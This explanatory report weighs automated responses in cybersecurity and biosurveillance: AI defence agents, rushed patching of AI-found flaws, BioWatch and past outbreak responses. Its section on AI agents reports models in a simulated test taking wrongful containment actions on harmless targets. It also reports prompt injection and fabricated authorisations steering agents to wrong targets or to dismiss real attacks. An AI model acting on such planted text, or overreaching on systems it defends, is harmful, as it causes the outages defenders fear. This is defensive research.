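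A detection model can also learn accidental patterns. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a model trained to recognise malware from the raw bytes of a file. The model sent 0.09% of harmless programs for further inspection when they were built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% when they were built with a set of tools absent from its training data. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools. A second model, which used features of the files' structure, remained accurate. A hospital that tested the first model only on its existing software could get excellent results, then find that the model flagged nearly a third of the harmless programs from a new supplier because they were built with different tools.

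### How AI agents perform

Newer agents based on large language models can investigate an alert and choose a response, and they compare well with older kinds of automation on standard tests. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes one that, without retraining, equalled the best specialised agent submitted to CAGE-2, a contest in defending a simulated network. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports an agent whose recovery time was 23% shorter than that of leading general-purpose models, but acknowledges that the evaluation needs more realistic timings.

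Such scores may hide the harm from wrong actions. Barnes (2026) measured this harm in *OpenSec* by putting four leading models of the time in charge of 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker sent a deceptive email, stole a password, moved to other machines and tried to take data. The model had 15 steps in which it could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts.

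| Model | Incidents in which it took containment action | Incidents with a wrongful action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly. They also acted against things that were not threats, taking about three wrongful actions for every seven correct ones. Barnes concludes that the models could detect attacks but lacked restraint.

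Every incident in the test contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often the models would disconnect something when there was no attack. The models date from 2025, and later ones may be more careful. The test also shows how a badly chosen score can reward overreaction. A correct action earned one point and a wrongful one lost half a point, so acting raised a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three. Barnes also capped the penalties, and DeepSeek got the highest score despite acting wrongly in 65% of incidents.

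Agents also have to read material that attackers wrote, such as the deceptive email. Barnes hid instructions in this material to steer the models towards the wrong targets. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions rarely worked, but instructions written to suit the situation succeeded in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker may therefore be able to use hidden instructions to make the defence cause the outage.

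Canale tested the opposite error, in which a model dismisses a real attack. He simulated a company of 200 people and 343 devices, based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, and had language models sort the alerts before human analysts saw them. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had caught.

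When Canale let an attacker retry after each failure, the most effective trick was a made-up explanation, such as a claim that the engineering team had authorised a suspicious program for an urgent repair. Within eight tries, the attacker got the weaker of two models to dismiss 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have reported. The stronger model, Gemini 4, dismissed 17% of such attacks within four tries.

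Fixed limits on what the model could decide helped considerably. Canale's final design sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was very confident. In the first three simulated periods, this design caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. In three new periods, it dismissed four of 23. The whole system caught 88% of the kinds of attack its designer had prepared for and 17% of the kinds he had held back, a large drop for a defence that will face attackers who invent new methods.

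Canale also compared automatic containment with having a person review every alert.

| | Automatic containment | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Alerts for people to review each day | 6 | 76 |

Automation was about three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks. It was therefore better overall only if the extra 20-minute wait would lose nearly half the benefit of containing an attack. That could be true of fast-spreading ransomware, but probably not of a spy who has been reading emails for months.

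Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. That error rate looks tolerable partly because Canale's simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the harmless activity stayed the same, correct actions would fall from 14 a day to about one a week. There would still be two wrongful actions a day, so 93% of all actions would be mistakes. By the hospitals' invented figures, acting automatically would still be just worthwhile, because a 7% chance of stopping an attack exceeds their threshold of 4.8%. It would not be worthwhile if a wrongful disconnection cost them $0.15 million instead of $0.1 million.

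These results come from simulations with unusually complete records. When Canale ran the detection methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods detected activity by the laboratory's test attackers only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. The records covered a single system, so they could not be compared with records from another.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

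In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned at the start of November 2026 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Software companies were finding and fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws.

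Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to free hacking frameworks, originally meant for testing defences, combined with cheap and capable AI models. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The agents in these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

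More frequent attacks make a defence more valuable even if it works no better than before. If the hospitals' yearly probability of an attack doubled from 10% to 20%, their expected gain from the agent would triple, from $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Faster attacks also do more damage while each response waits for a person to approve it.

The NCSC's account supports automation less than the headline suggests. The attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. A hospital that buys a defensive AI agent while leaving old passwords in use is comparing the agent with a poor baseline. Changing the passwords could remove much of the same risk without the danger of an agent disconnecting a heart monitor. The attacks are also noisy for now, so simple detectors can catch many of them, although the NCSC warns that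 future attack frameworks may be stealthier.

### Acting without human approval

The best argument for letting a defence act without human approval is that approval can arrive too late. Withers expects that AI systems may eventually carry out entire attacks at machine speed with no human involvement. People also cannot review many more alerts than they do now. When staff and traffic grew tenfold in Canale's simulation, the share of attacks that one of the detection systems could find while raising no more than ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. Without an automatic response, an attack at night may go unanswered for an hour, while a laptop isolated by mistake is back on the network in minutes.

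The British government is acting on this argument. Computer Weekly reports that Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants to build AI agents into "machine-speed cyber defence". According to The Record, some agents in the planned system, Cyber Shield, would probe important networks for weaknesses while others defended them in real time. The networks' owners would keep control of the agents.

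Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent can tell whether it succeeded, because the malware either makes contact or doesn't, and the attacker usually loses little if it fails. A defender's agent acts on systems that people are using, often with no clear sign that its action worked. A bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

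CSET adds that AI may concentrate too much control in a single target, and that removing manual controls could leave an organisation less able to cope during an attack. The hospitals would have this problem if an intruder took over the agent and staff no longer knew how to isolate a ward's computers themselves.

The evidence so far favours Chismon's case for human approval of any action that could stop a hospital or company from working, though approval is a weaker safeguard than he suggests if the person on call approves everything. The models in Barnes's test acted on the wrong target too often, and both Barnes and Canale found that attackers could mislead them. Chismon's five tests for automation are how far an action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether staff can reverse it. Disconnecting one office laptop passes them fairly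 easily, and Canale also supports automatic action in a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and little can go wrong. Changing a firewall rule for all six hospitals fails at least the first three. The agent could prepare that change in seconds and leave the decision to a person.

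## Emergency patching of flaws found by AI

An agent that disconnects computers responds to an attack already under way, while a patch, a change that removes a security flaw from a program, can keep an attack from starting. But a patch may also break software that people depend on, so careful organisations try it on test machines for some days before installing it everywhere.

AI makes the days spent testing a patch more dangerous. AI tools find flaws faster than organisations can test the patches, and each flaw stays open until somebody patches it. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use language models for this work. A hospital that spends a week testing a patch may be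 in more danger that week than before the patch came out.

Skipping the tests is risky too. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change kernels and network components that everything else relies on (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

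### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November 2026 several large computer systems failed within six days.

| Date | What failed | Cause given | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including email and Teams | Hidden defect from a July update | None known |
| 13 November | The US air traffic control network | Bad installation of a router | None known |
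| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Alleged by a senator's office and others |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | Internal update | None known |
| 17 November | The classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language | Stated by the director of national intelligence |

The NSA's failure is the clearest case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after staff patched them against flaws in PHP, which runs many of the world's websites. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of trouble on the network employees use to exchange classified information. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters because logging in put the most strain on the system, according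 to a source in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). Sources also said that intelligence work went on as usual. If so, the patch disrupted some days of office work, which is probably much less harmful than a spy inside the same network would be. But Matishak does not name these sources, and they may have had reason to downplay the trouble.

The evidence about the banks is weaker. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the bank outages to botched patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper's claim that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing in private. The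 newspaper's sources were three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's publication did not verify the claim.

Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, made the most direct statement. He attributed the banks' troubles to cybersecurity patching driven by AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan was in a position to know about his own bank, which also had an outage that week, but he had an interest in an explanation that made the outage look like a result of being careful.

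A security patch probably did not cause the air traffic failure. Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, told Congress that technicians had failed to install a router in Arkansas on 21 October. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician came back on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre optic line was still interfering with it. The router triggered a flood of messages that made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the government stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither explanation involves a security patch, but both are examples of what can happen when someone changes part of an old network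 without knowing how the rest will react.

Microsoft's outage shows a limit of testing. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a defect in how it had configured Windows on its email servers. The defect stopped the servers only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto them and North American use was at its peak. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage affected 74 countries. A week of tests in July would probably have missed this fault, which needed all three conditions at once and lay dormant for months. Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage, but did not say what the July update was for.

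Clayton told a congressional committee on 18 November that he had seen no indication that the outages were related, and officials denied that any of them was a cyberattack. Yet the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that companies' patching was sometimes causing "short-term disruption". Both statements can be true, because several organisations can each break their own systems by patching in a hurry, without an attacker or a shared faulty component. The number of outages caused by rushed patching is still disputed. The public evidence supports it as the cause at the NSA and makes it plausible at the banks.

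AI's role is also uncertain. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI helped find the PHP flaws, but Matishak reported during the NSA's outage that nobody knew whether a person or an AI had found the flaw responsible.

### How many flaws are urgent

Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in its software in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys published in The Straits Times. That multiple slightly exaggerates the trend because November 2025 was unusually quiet. Stanciuc gives about 1,400 flaws for October 2026, about eight times the roughly 170 a year earlier.

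Patching now takes far more work. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that an AI model had exposed. The danger has not necessarily grown as fast, because most of these flaws were presumably in the software before anyone found them.

Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, counted 100,000 that researchers and suppliers made public between January and mid-November 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. The true share is higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers will exploit other flaws later. But even if it were five times as high, 93% of the flaws would never be exploited. A security team that treats every patch as an emergency therefore repeatedly takes the risk of an untested change to fix flaws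 that nobody attacks.

### Patching now or testing for a week

Suppose the six hospitals receive a patch for their records system. If they install it at once, there is a 2% chance that it causes an outage costing $5 million. If they test it for a week first, that chance falls to 0.4%, but attackers have a week to use the flaw, and a breach would cost $20 million. All these figures are invented.

Installing the patch at once brings an expected outage loss of $100,000, and testing reduces this to $20,000. The week of testing therefore saves $80,000, and it is worth having unless the expected loss from a breach that week is larger. The break-even probability of a breach is

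(2% − 0.4%) × $5 million / $20 million = 0.4%.

The hospitals should patch now only if the chance of a breach during the week exceeds 0.4%. If the test costs $30,000 in staff time, the saving falls to $50,000 and the threshold to 0.25%.

A flaw under active attack easily passes the threshold. If criminals are already breaking into hospitals through it, the chance of a breach might be 3% in a week, an expected loss of $600,000. For an average flaw, the hospitals can multiply VulnCheck's figure of a 1.4% chance that attackers ever exploit it by the same 3%, which gives about 0.04%, a tenth of the threshold. Even that is too high, because it assumes that any attacks would come during the week of testing.

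The difference adds up over many patches. The table shows the expected losses from 100 patches, assuming attackers are exploiting 1.4 of the flaws on average.

| Policy | Loss from outages | Loss from breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install all at once | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Test all for a week | $2 million | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Install at once only if attackers are using the flaw | $2.1 million | $0 | $2.1 million |

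The last policy requires the hospitals to know which flaws attackers are using. If they learn of only half, the total rises to about $2.5 million, which is still the lowest. A harder problem is that suppliers often put many repairs into one update. The hospitals then have fewer updates to handle, but cannot install the urgent repair without the others.

The threshold also depends on what the patch could break. If an outage would cost $50 million, perhaps because the same system controls drug pumps, the threshold rises to 4%. Even the flaw under active attack should then wait for a test, and the hospitals should look for another way to protect the system in the meantime. Taking it off the internet, for example, might stop most attacks. In the original example, a temporary measure that stopped three-quarters of attacks would raise the threshold from 0.4% to 1.6%.

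Faster attackers don't change the 0.4% threshold, but they cause more flaws to exceed it. Suppose that once attackers have worked out how to exploit a flaw, the chance of a breach is 0.1% a day. If they need ten days to work it out from the patch, a week of testing adds no risk. If AI lets them do it in one day, a week of testing leaves the hospitals open to attack for six days, with a 0.6% chance of a breach. Suppose also that a two-day test would cut the chance of an outage to 0.8%.

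| | Expected loss if attackers need ten days | Expected loss if attackers need one day |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Test for two days | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Test for a week | $20,000 | $140,000 |

Against the faster attackers, installing a patch at once is better than testing it for a week, but testing it for two days is better than either. This assumes that the first days of testing find most of the faults, which seems likely for a crash at start-up but unlikely for a defect like Microsoft's. A two-day test is still too long for the flaw already under attack, because it would add about $170,000 in expected breach losses and save only $60,000 in outages.

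### Patches written by AI

If AI could also write reliable patches, repair might catch up with discovery. The best-known early test was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that searched for flaws and repaired them without human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11.

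That was a good result for the time, but patches are easier to judge in a contest with planted flaws, because the organisers know what a correct repair has to do. In ordinary work, a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose an attacker can crash the hospitals' records system by typing in an extremely long name. A patch that checks the length of names on the admissions form would stop that attack, but might leave the same weakness in the form for laboratory results. A patch that rejects every name over 20 letters would protect both forms but also reject some real patients.

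Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues in November 2026 that AI is "not quite as good" at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. He gave no error rate, and his comparison would hold even if AI were good at both. A plausible reason for the gap is that an attack needs to work only once, and the attacker can see when it has. A repair is much harder to check because it has to withstand every attack on the flaw and leave everything else running.

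Amit Shah, the head of the AI company InstaLILY, makes a related point to Forlini. An AI may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else fixing it will break, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Asking a second AI to check the patch helps less if both tend to miss the same problems.

Officials and executives blamed the November 2026 outages on patches for flaws that AI had found, but none of their statements establishes that AI wrote the patches. The outages therefore do not settle how reliable AI-written patches are. The NSA's trouble is better evidence about hurried installation than about the quality of AI's repairs.

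The hospitals' calculation can allow for an unreliable patch. Suppose an AI offers one today, while the supplier's own patch, fully tested, will arrive in a week. The AI's patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage and an 80% chance of really closing the flaw. It adds $200,000 in expected outage losses and removes four-fifths of the week's risk of a breach, so the break-even probability is

4% × $5 million / (80% × $20 million) = 1.25%.

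That is about three times the threshold for the ordinary patch. At 3%, the flaw under active attack still justifies installing the AI's version, but many less urgent flaws would not. The hospitals would also have to treat the flaw as open until the supplier's patch arrived. If they believed the AI had fixed it and lifted their temporary protections, a patch that failed to close the flaw could leave them worse off than no patch.

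### Giving defenders the tools first

A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them, so some AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held it back from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software. OpenAI has also offered some of its security models first to defenders it has vetted.

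The main reason is that a head start can make patching routine instead of urgent. If attackers cannot find a flaw for a month, the software's supplier can write a patch without rushing and test it on many kinds of machine. In the hospitals' example, a week in which nobody can attack the flaw is worth up to $80,000 per patch, the whole saving from testing. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. She said it lets companies find ten times as many flaws, though some patches cause problems when companies install them on a large scale.

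The head start mostly benefits whoever receives the model. A small hospital outside the scheme sees a supplier's patch only when it is published, and attackers can start studying it at the same time. If the supplier has used the extra time to test the patch well, the hospital can install it quickly with less risk. If the supplier has used the time only to find more flaws, the hospital gets more patches and no more time to test them.

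Deciding who gets the model is also difficult. It makes sense to start with large companies, because they can make the most of it and repairs to their products protect many other people. But small organisations often have the weakest defences, and a private company's choice of partners can give some firms an advantage over their competitors. Giving more organisations access would protect more software, but it would also make the model, or a list of unrepaired flaws, more likely to reach an attacker.

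Attackers may not wait for the official release. According to Stanciuc, the banks and agencies that rushed their patches did so partly because they knew attackers had similar tools. A head start is useful only if it lasts longer than the time needed to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. If rival models are two months behind and a supplier takes three months to clear its backlog, the last flaws on its list will still need emergency patches.

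Security specialists disagree about whether the backlog will clear. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit group, expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compares the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse. This is a good argument for old software, because a properly repaired flaw stays repaired and the outage happens only once. It is weaker for software that changes constantly, since new code brings new flaws. The comparison also leaves out the choice the hospitals face with most patches, which is whether to install them today or wait until next week, when engineers have checked that they work.

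## Biosurveillance alarms and the responses they trigger

Health officials face a choice like the one hospitals face about a patch. If they act on the first sign of an outbreak, they may treat or confine people unnecessarily, and if they wait for confirmation, the disease may spread. The detector itself rarely hurts anyone, but if a city gives antibiotics to a million people because of a false alarm from an air sampler, the drugs might harm some of them. An assessment of biosurveillance therefore has to cover the response as well as the detector.

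Clinical reports are the oldest source of warning. Doctors and laboratories report certain diseases to health departments, which may also count symptoms such as fever among emergency patients. These reports begin only after people fall ill and seek care. Wastewater testing can detect infections in people who never see a doctor, but it does not show who they are. Air samplers may detect a microbe before anyone has symptoms, if the wind carries it to them.

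Laboratories usually test such samples with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR finds only the microbes the laboratory has chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it could reveal a microbe nobody expected. AI programs search the results, along with patient records and news reports, for unusual patterns.

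### How BioWatch works

The United States started BioWatch, a network of air samplers, in 2003, two years after letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. The Department of Homeland Security had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement.

Each sampler draws air through a filter, which a worker collects and takes to a laboratory. The laboratory runs one PCR test for each microbe on the list. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other parts of that microbe's genome. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result". The result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the microbe reaches the sampler. A committee of local health officials and emergency services then decides what to do.

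The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Biosurveillance* (2015) counts 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, about one a month, none of them linked to an attack or a threat to public health. If today's 600 or so samplers had run daily for all twelve years, only about one filter in 18,000 would have set off an alarm, but attacks were so much rarer that every alarm was false.

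Twelve years without a detected attack are little evidence that BioWatch would detect one. DHS officials said it could detect any attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that they had never specified how well the equipment had to perform to meet that standard, and that their computer models did not incorporate the equipment's test results. Testers could not release live anthrax in a city, so they relied on sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. GAO advised DHS to establish what the existing system could do before upgrading it.

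Four years earlier, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had similarly concluded in *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) that the rush to deploy the system had left little opportunity to test it.

### Correct detections that are still false alarms

DHS did not accept that the alarms were "false positives", because the tests had detected their target DNA. The National Academies committee replied that if there was no attack, the alarm is false for the people who have to respond to it. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different fixes.

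| Cause of the alarm | Was the DNA in the air? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination or a mix-up in the laboratory | No | Cleaner handling and a repeat test |
| A harmless relative with some of the same DNA | Yes | Tests for more parts of the genome |
| The dangerous microbe, living naturally nearby | Yes | Records of what is normal in the area |
| An attack | Yes | Treatment for those exposed |

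Most of the BioWatch alarms belong in the second row. Tests for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, reacted to a related bacterium that lives in the environment and does not cause disease. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. Repeating the test more carefully would not have helped, because the relative's DNA really was on the filter.

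In 2011 DHS adopted a stricter standard for a positive test, which meant fewer false alarms but a higher risk of missing an attack. In 2012 it introduced tests that could distinguish the dangerous species from their harmless relatives, which should allow fewer false alarms without raising that risk. There were no alarms from then until the end of 2014. GAO did not confirm that the changes were the reason, since the number of alarms had always varied a lot from year to year. Such tests also need updating, because microbes evolve and new relatives appear.

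### Alarms that nobody acts on

The National Academies committee listed seven conditions that must all hold for BioWatch to save lives. For example, the attack must happen where there are samplers, the wind must blow towards them, officials must correctly conclude that the alarm is real, and health departments may have to get drugs to several million people within two or three days. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all seven would hold in about a fifth of attacks.

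The response may be most likely to fail when officials decide whether to act. Some officials told the committee that they probably would not hand out preventive drugs on the basis of a BioWatch alarm alone, and would wait until patients appeared. They needed the public's trust in an emergency and did not want to lose it by responding to an attack that had not happened. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said officials need assurance that the system is "not crying wolf", according to WGCU (2015).

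This is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to a detector after repeated errors. It may be a sensible response to a poor detector. Suppose that giving antibiotics to a million people costs $100 million in drugs, lost work and side effects if the alarm is false, and saves 2,000 lives if it is true. If each life is valued at $10 million, the gain is $20 billion, so officials should act when an alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. Suppose also that BioWatch has a 1 in 200 chance each year of detecting a real attack. If it gives twelve false alarms a year, any one alarm has about a 0.04% chance of being real, and officials are right to wait. If it gives one false alarm every two years, the chance is about 1%, and they should act.

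Officials may keep the habits they learned from the old detector after engineers have fixed it. DHS gave them other reasons for distrust. In 2005, tests found signs of one of the listed microbes on the National Mall in Washington. The evidence did not fully meet the standard for an alarm, and local officials heard about it only four or five days later, from a different agency. DHS also withheld technical information about the tests from some of the laboratory directors who had to declare the alarms.

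Short of mass treatment, officials can collect more samples, ask hospitals about unusual patients and move drugs closer to the city. But the committee estimated that new environmental samples and health data might take one or two days to arrive, which could use up most of the warning time BioWatch had provided.

BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in 2015. If it would save 2,000 lives in one of every five attacks, it breaks even when the probability of an attack is about 2% a year, before counting the cost of responding to false alarms. If officials always wait for patients to appear before responding to an alarm, its early warnings would save hardly anyone, though it might still help locate the release. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Saving Sisyphus* says that sick people arriving at hospitals are far more likely than BioWatch to reveal an attack first, and that responding to false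 alarms is expensive.

Neither of the two official reviews fully compares the benefit of responding to an alarm with the harm of responding by mistake. GAO audited testing and technology, and the National Academies committee had no mandate to judge how likely an attack was or whether health departments could deliver the drugs in time. Without both estimates, nobody can work out whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

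### Attempts to replace BioWatch

DHS first tried to build a "lab-in-a-box" that would sample and test the air automatically and report within six hours. The estimated cost rose from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion, Federal News Network reports, and DHS cancelled the project in 2014. Testing the air six times a day instead of once would also have increased false alarms to about 75 a year at the old error rate.

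The next project, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, combined continuous sensors with an anomaly-detection algorithm. GAO's *Biodefense* warned in 2021 that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce the same signal as a biological weapon. DHS hoped the algorithm would filter out these false alarms, but nobody had used an anomaly-detection algorithm for this purpose in a city. DHS later paused the project to reassess it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. GAO found that by March 2024 DHS had still not shown that it was checking whether the technology was ready before making major decisions about it.

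The old BioWatch system is still running. Workers collect filters by hand every day from more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026). The emergency management agency FEMA now runs the programme, and the 2027 budget proposal would continue to fund it, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals.

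BioWatch has large gaps in coverage. WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk of Bioterrorism* summarises an inspector general's finding that the system looked for only 6 of 14 known threats. Workers also failed to collect 906 samples because samplers had lost power, in some cases after being unplugged. A city that became less vigilant because it had BioWatch would be overestimating its protection.

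*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) suggests that nobody closed BioWatch, despite its obvious flaws, because whoever did would be blamed if an attack followed that it might have detected. That fear is understandable, but it leaves out what the same money could do elsewhere, such as pay for faster testing in hospitals.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

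In 1976 American officials acted on an early alarm. A recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza that February, and laboratories identified a swine flu virus. Blood tests suggested it had infected up to 230 soldiers. Scientists thought it resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

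Vaccination began in October, and about 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. By then doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and no pandemic occurred.

Investigators counted 532 cases of the syndrome among vaccinated people, about 30 of them fatal. Some of these people would have fallen ill without the vaccine. The excess was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases.

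The laboratories had correctly identified a new virus that was passing from person to person, so the alarm was sound. But the forecast that the virus would spread beyond the base proved wrong.

The deaths from the syndrome do not by themselves make the decision a bad one. The relatively mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans. In a similar pandemic, vaccinating a fifth of the population with a vaccine that prevented two-thirds of deaths would have saved about 13,000 people. Counting deaths alone, the vaccine was worth giving if the chance of such a pandemic exceeded about 0.2%. In March, a higher estimate was reasonable because the new virus was apparently contagious and officials had no way to know how far it had spread. Manufacturers also needed months to produce the vaccine, so officials could not wait until autumn to order it.

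The government could have stored the 1976 swine flu vaccine and watched for new cases before using it. By October, the virus had gone eight months without causing an outbreak outside the army base at Fort Dix, and the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without one. If the virus had returned, distributing the vaccine would have taken weeks and some people would have died in the meantime, but this had become much less likely. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the vaccination programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not planning to reconsider.

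Nobody could have predicted the syndrome from the vaccine trials, which involved several thousand people. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 will probably not appear in a trial of that size, yet it will harm hundreds when 45 million people receive the vaccine. Officials considering mass treatment should allow for harm that no trial has revealed. They should watch for it, as American doctors and health departments did in 1976.

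### The cost of responding late

The COVID-19 pandemic shows the opposite error, responding too late. England went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. In 2025, Britain's official inquiry cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That is several hundred times the number of people who died of Guillain-Barré syndrome after being vaccinated against swine flu in 1976.

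Not every alarm justifies a lockdown. A mistaken lockdown closes schools and businesses and delays medical care, so it does far more harm than a mistaken order for vaccine. The inquiry also found that if the government had imposed milder restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Early warning is most valuable when it allows a cheap and reversible response, such as preparing tests, tracing contacts or ordering vaccine without yet giving it to anyone.

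HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online news for signs of disease, flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, twelve weeks before England's lockdown. It rated their seriousness at only three out of five. Late detection was not the main cause of the delay, and an even earlier alert would have helped little unless governments had been readier to act on it.

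### Lead times and false alarms in newer systems

A biosurveillance system's measured lead time is often shorter than its publicity suggests, and it depends on the date used for comparison. Researchers in New Haven, Connecticut, tracked the coronavirus in sewage sludge in spring 2020. The sludge gave six to eight days' warning before officials reported positive tests, but at most two days' warning relative to when patients took those tests. Most of the advantage came from slow reporting, which a health department could fix without sewage testing.

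Sequencing can give earlier warning of a disease that doctors do not expect. In Houston, researchers found measles in wastewater collected on 7 January 2025, ten days before health officials confirmed two cases in the area. But those ten days are counted from collection, and nobody could respond until the sample had been sequenced and analysed. Both studies measured how early a signal appeared, but not how much harm a mistaken response to one would do.

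False alarms could become a larger problem as systems search for more targets. BioWatch had trouble with two of the handful of microbes it tested for. A sequencing system that checked 10,000 genetic signals a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, would average one false alarm a day. It would also find many harmless, uncatalogued microbes, as BioWatch found the relatives of *Francisella*.

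News coverage can also distort the estimates of algorithms that learn from indirect signs of illness. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into a search engine. It missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. People search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill, so a news report about a possible outbreak can create the signal that seems to confirm it.

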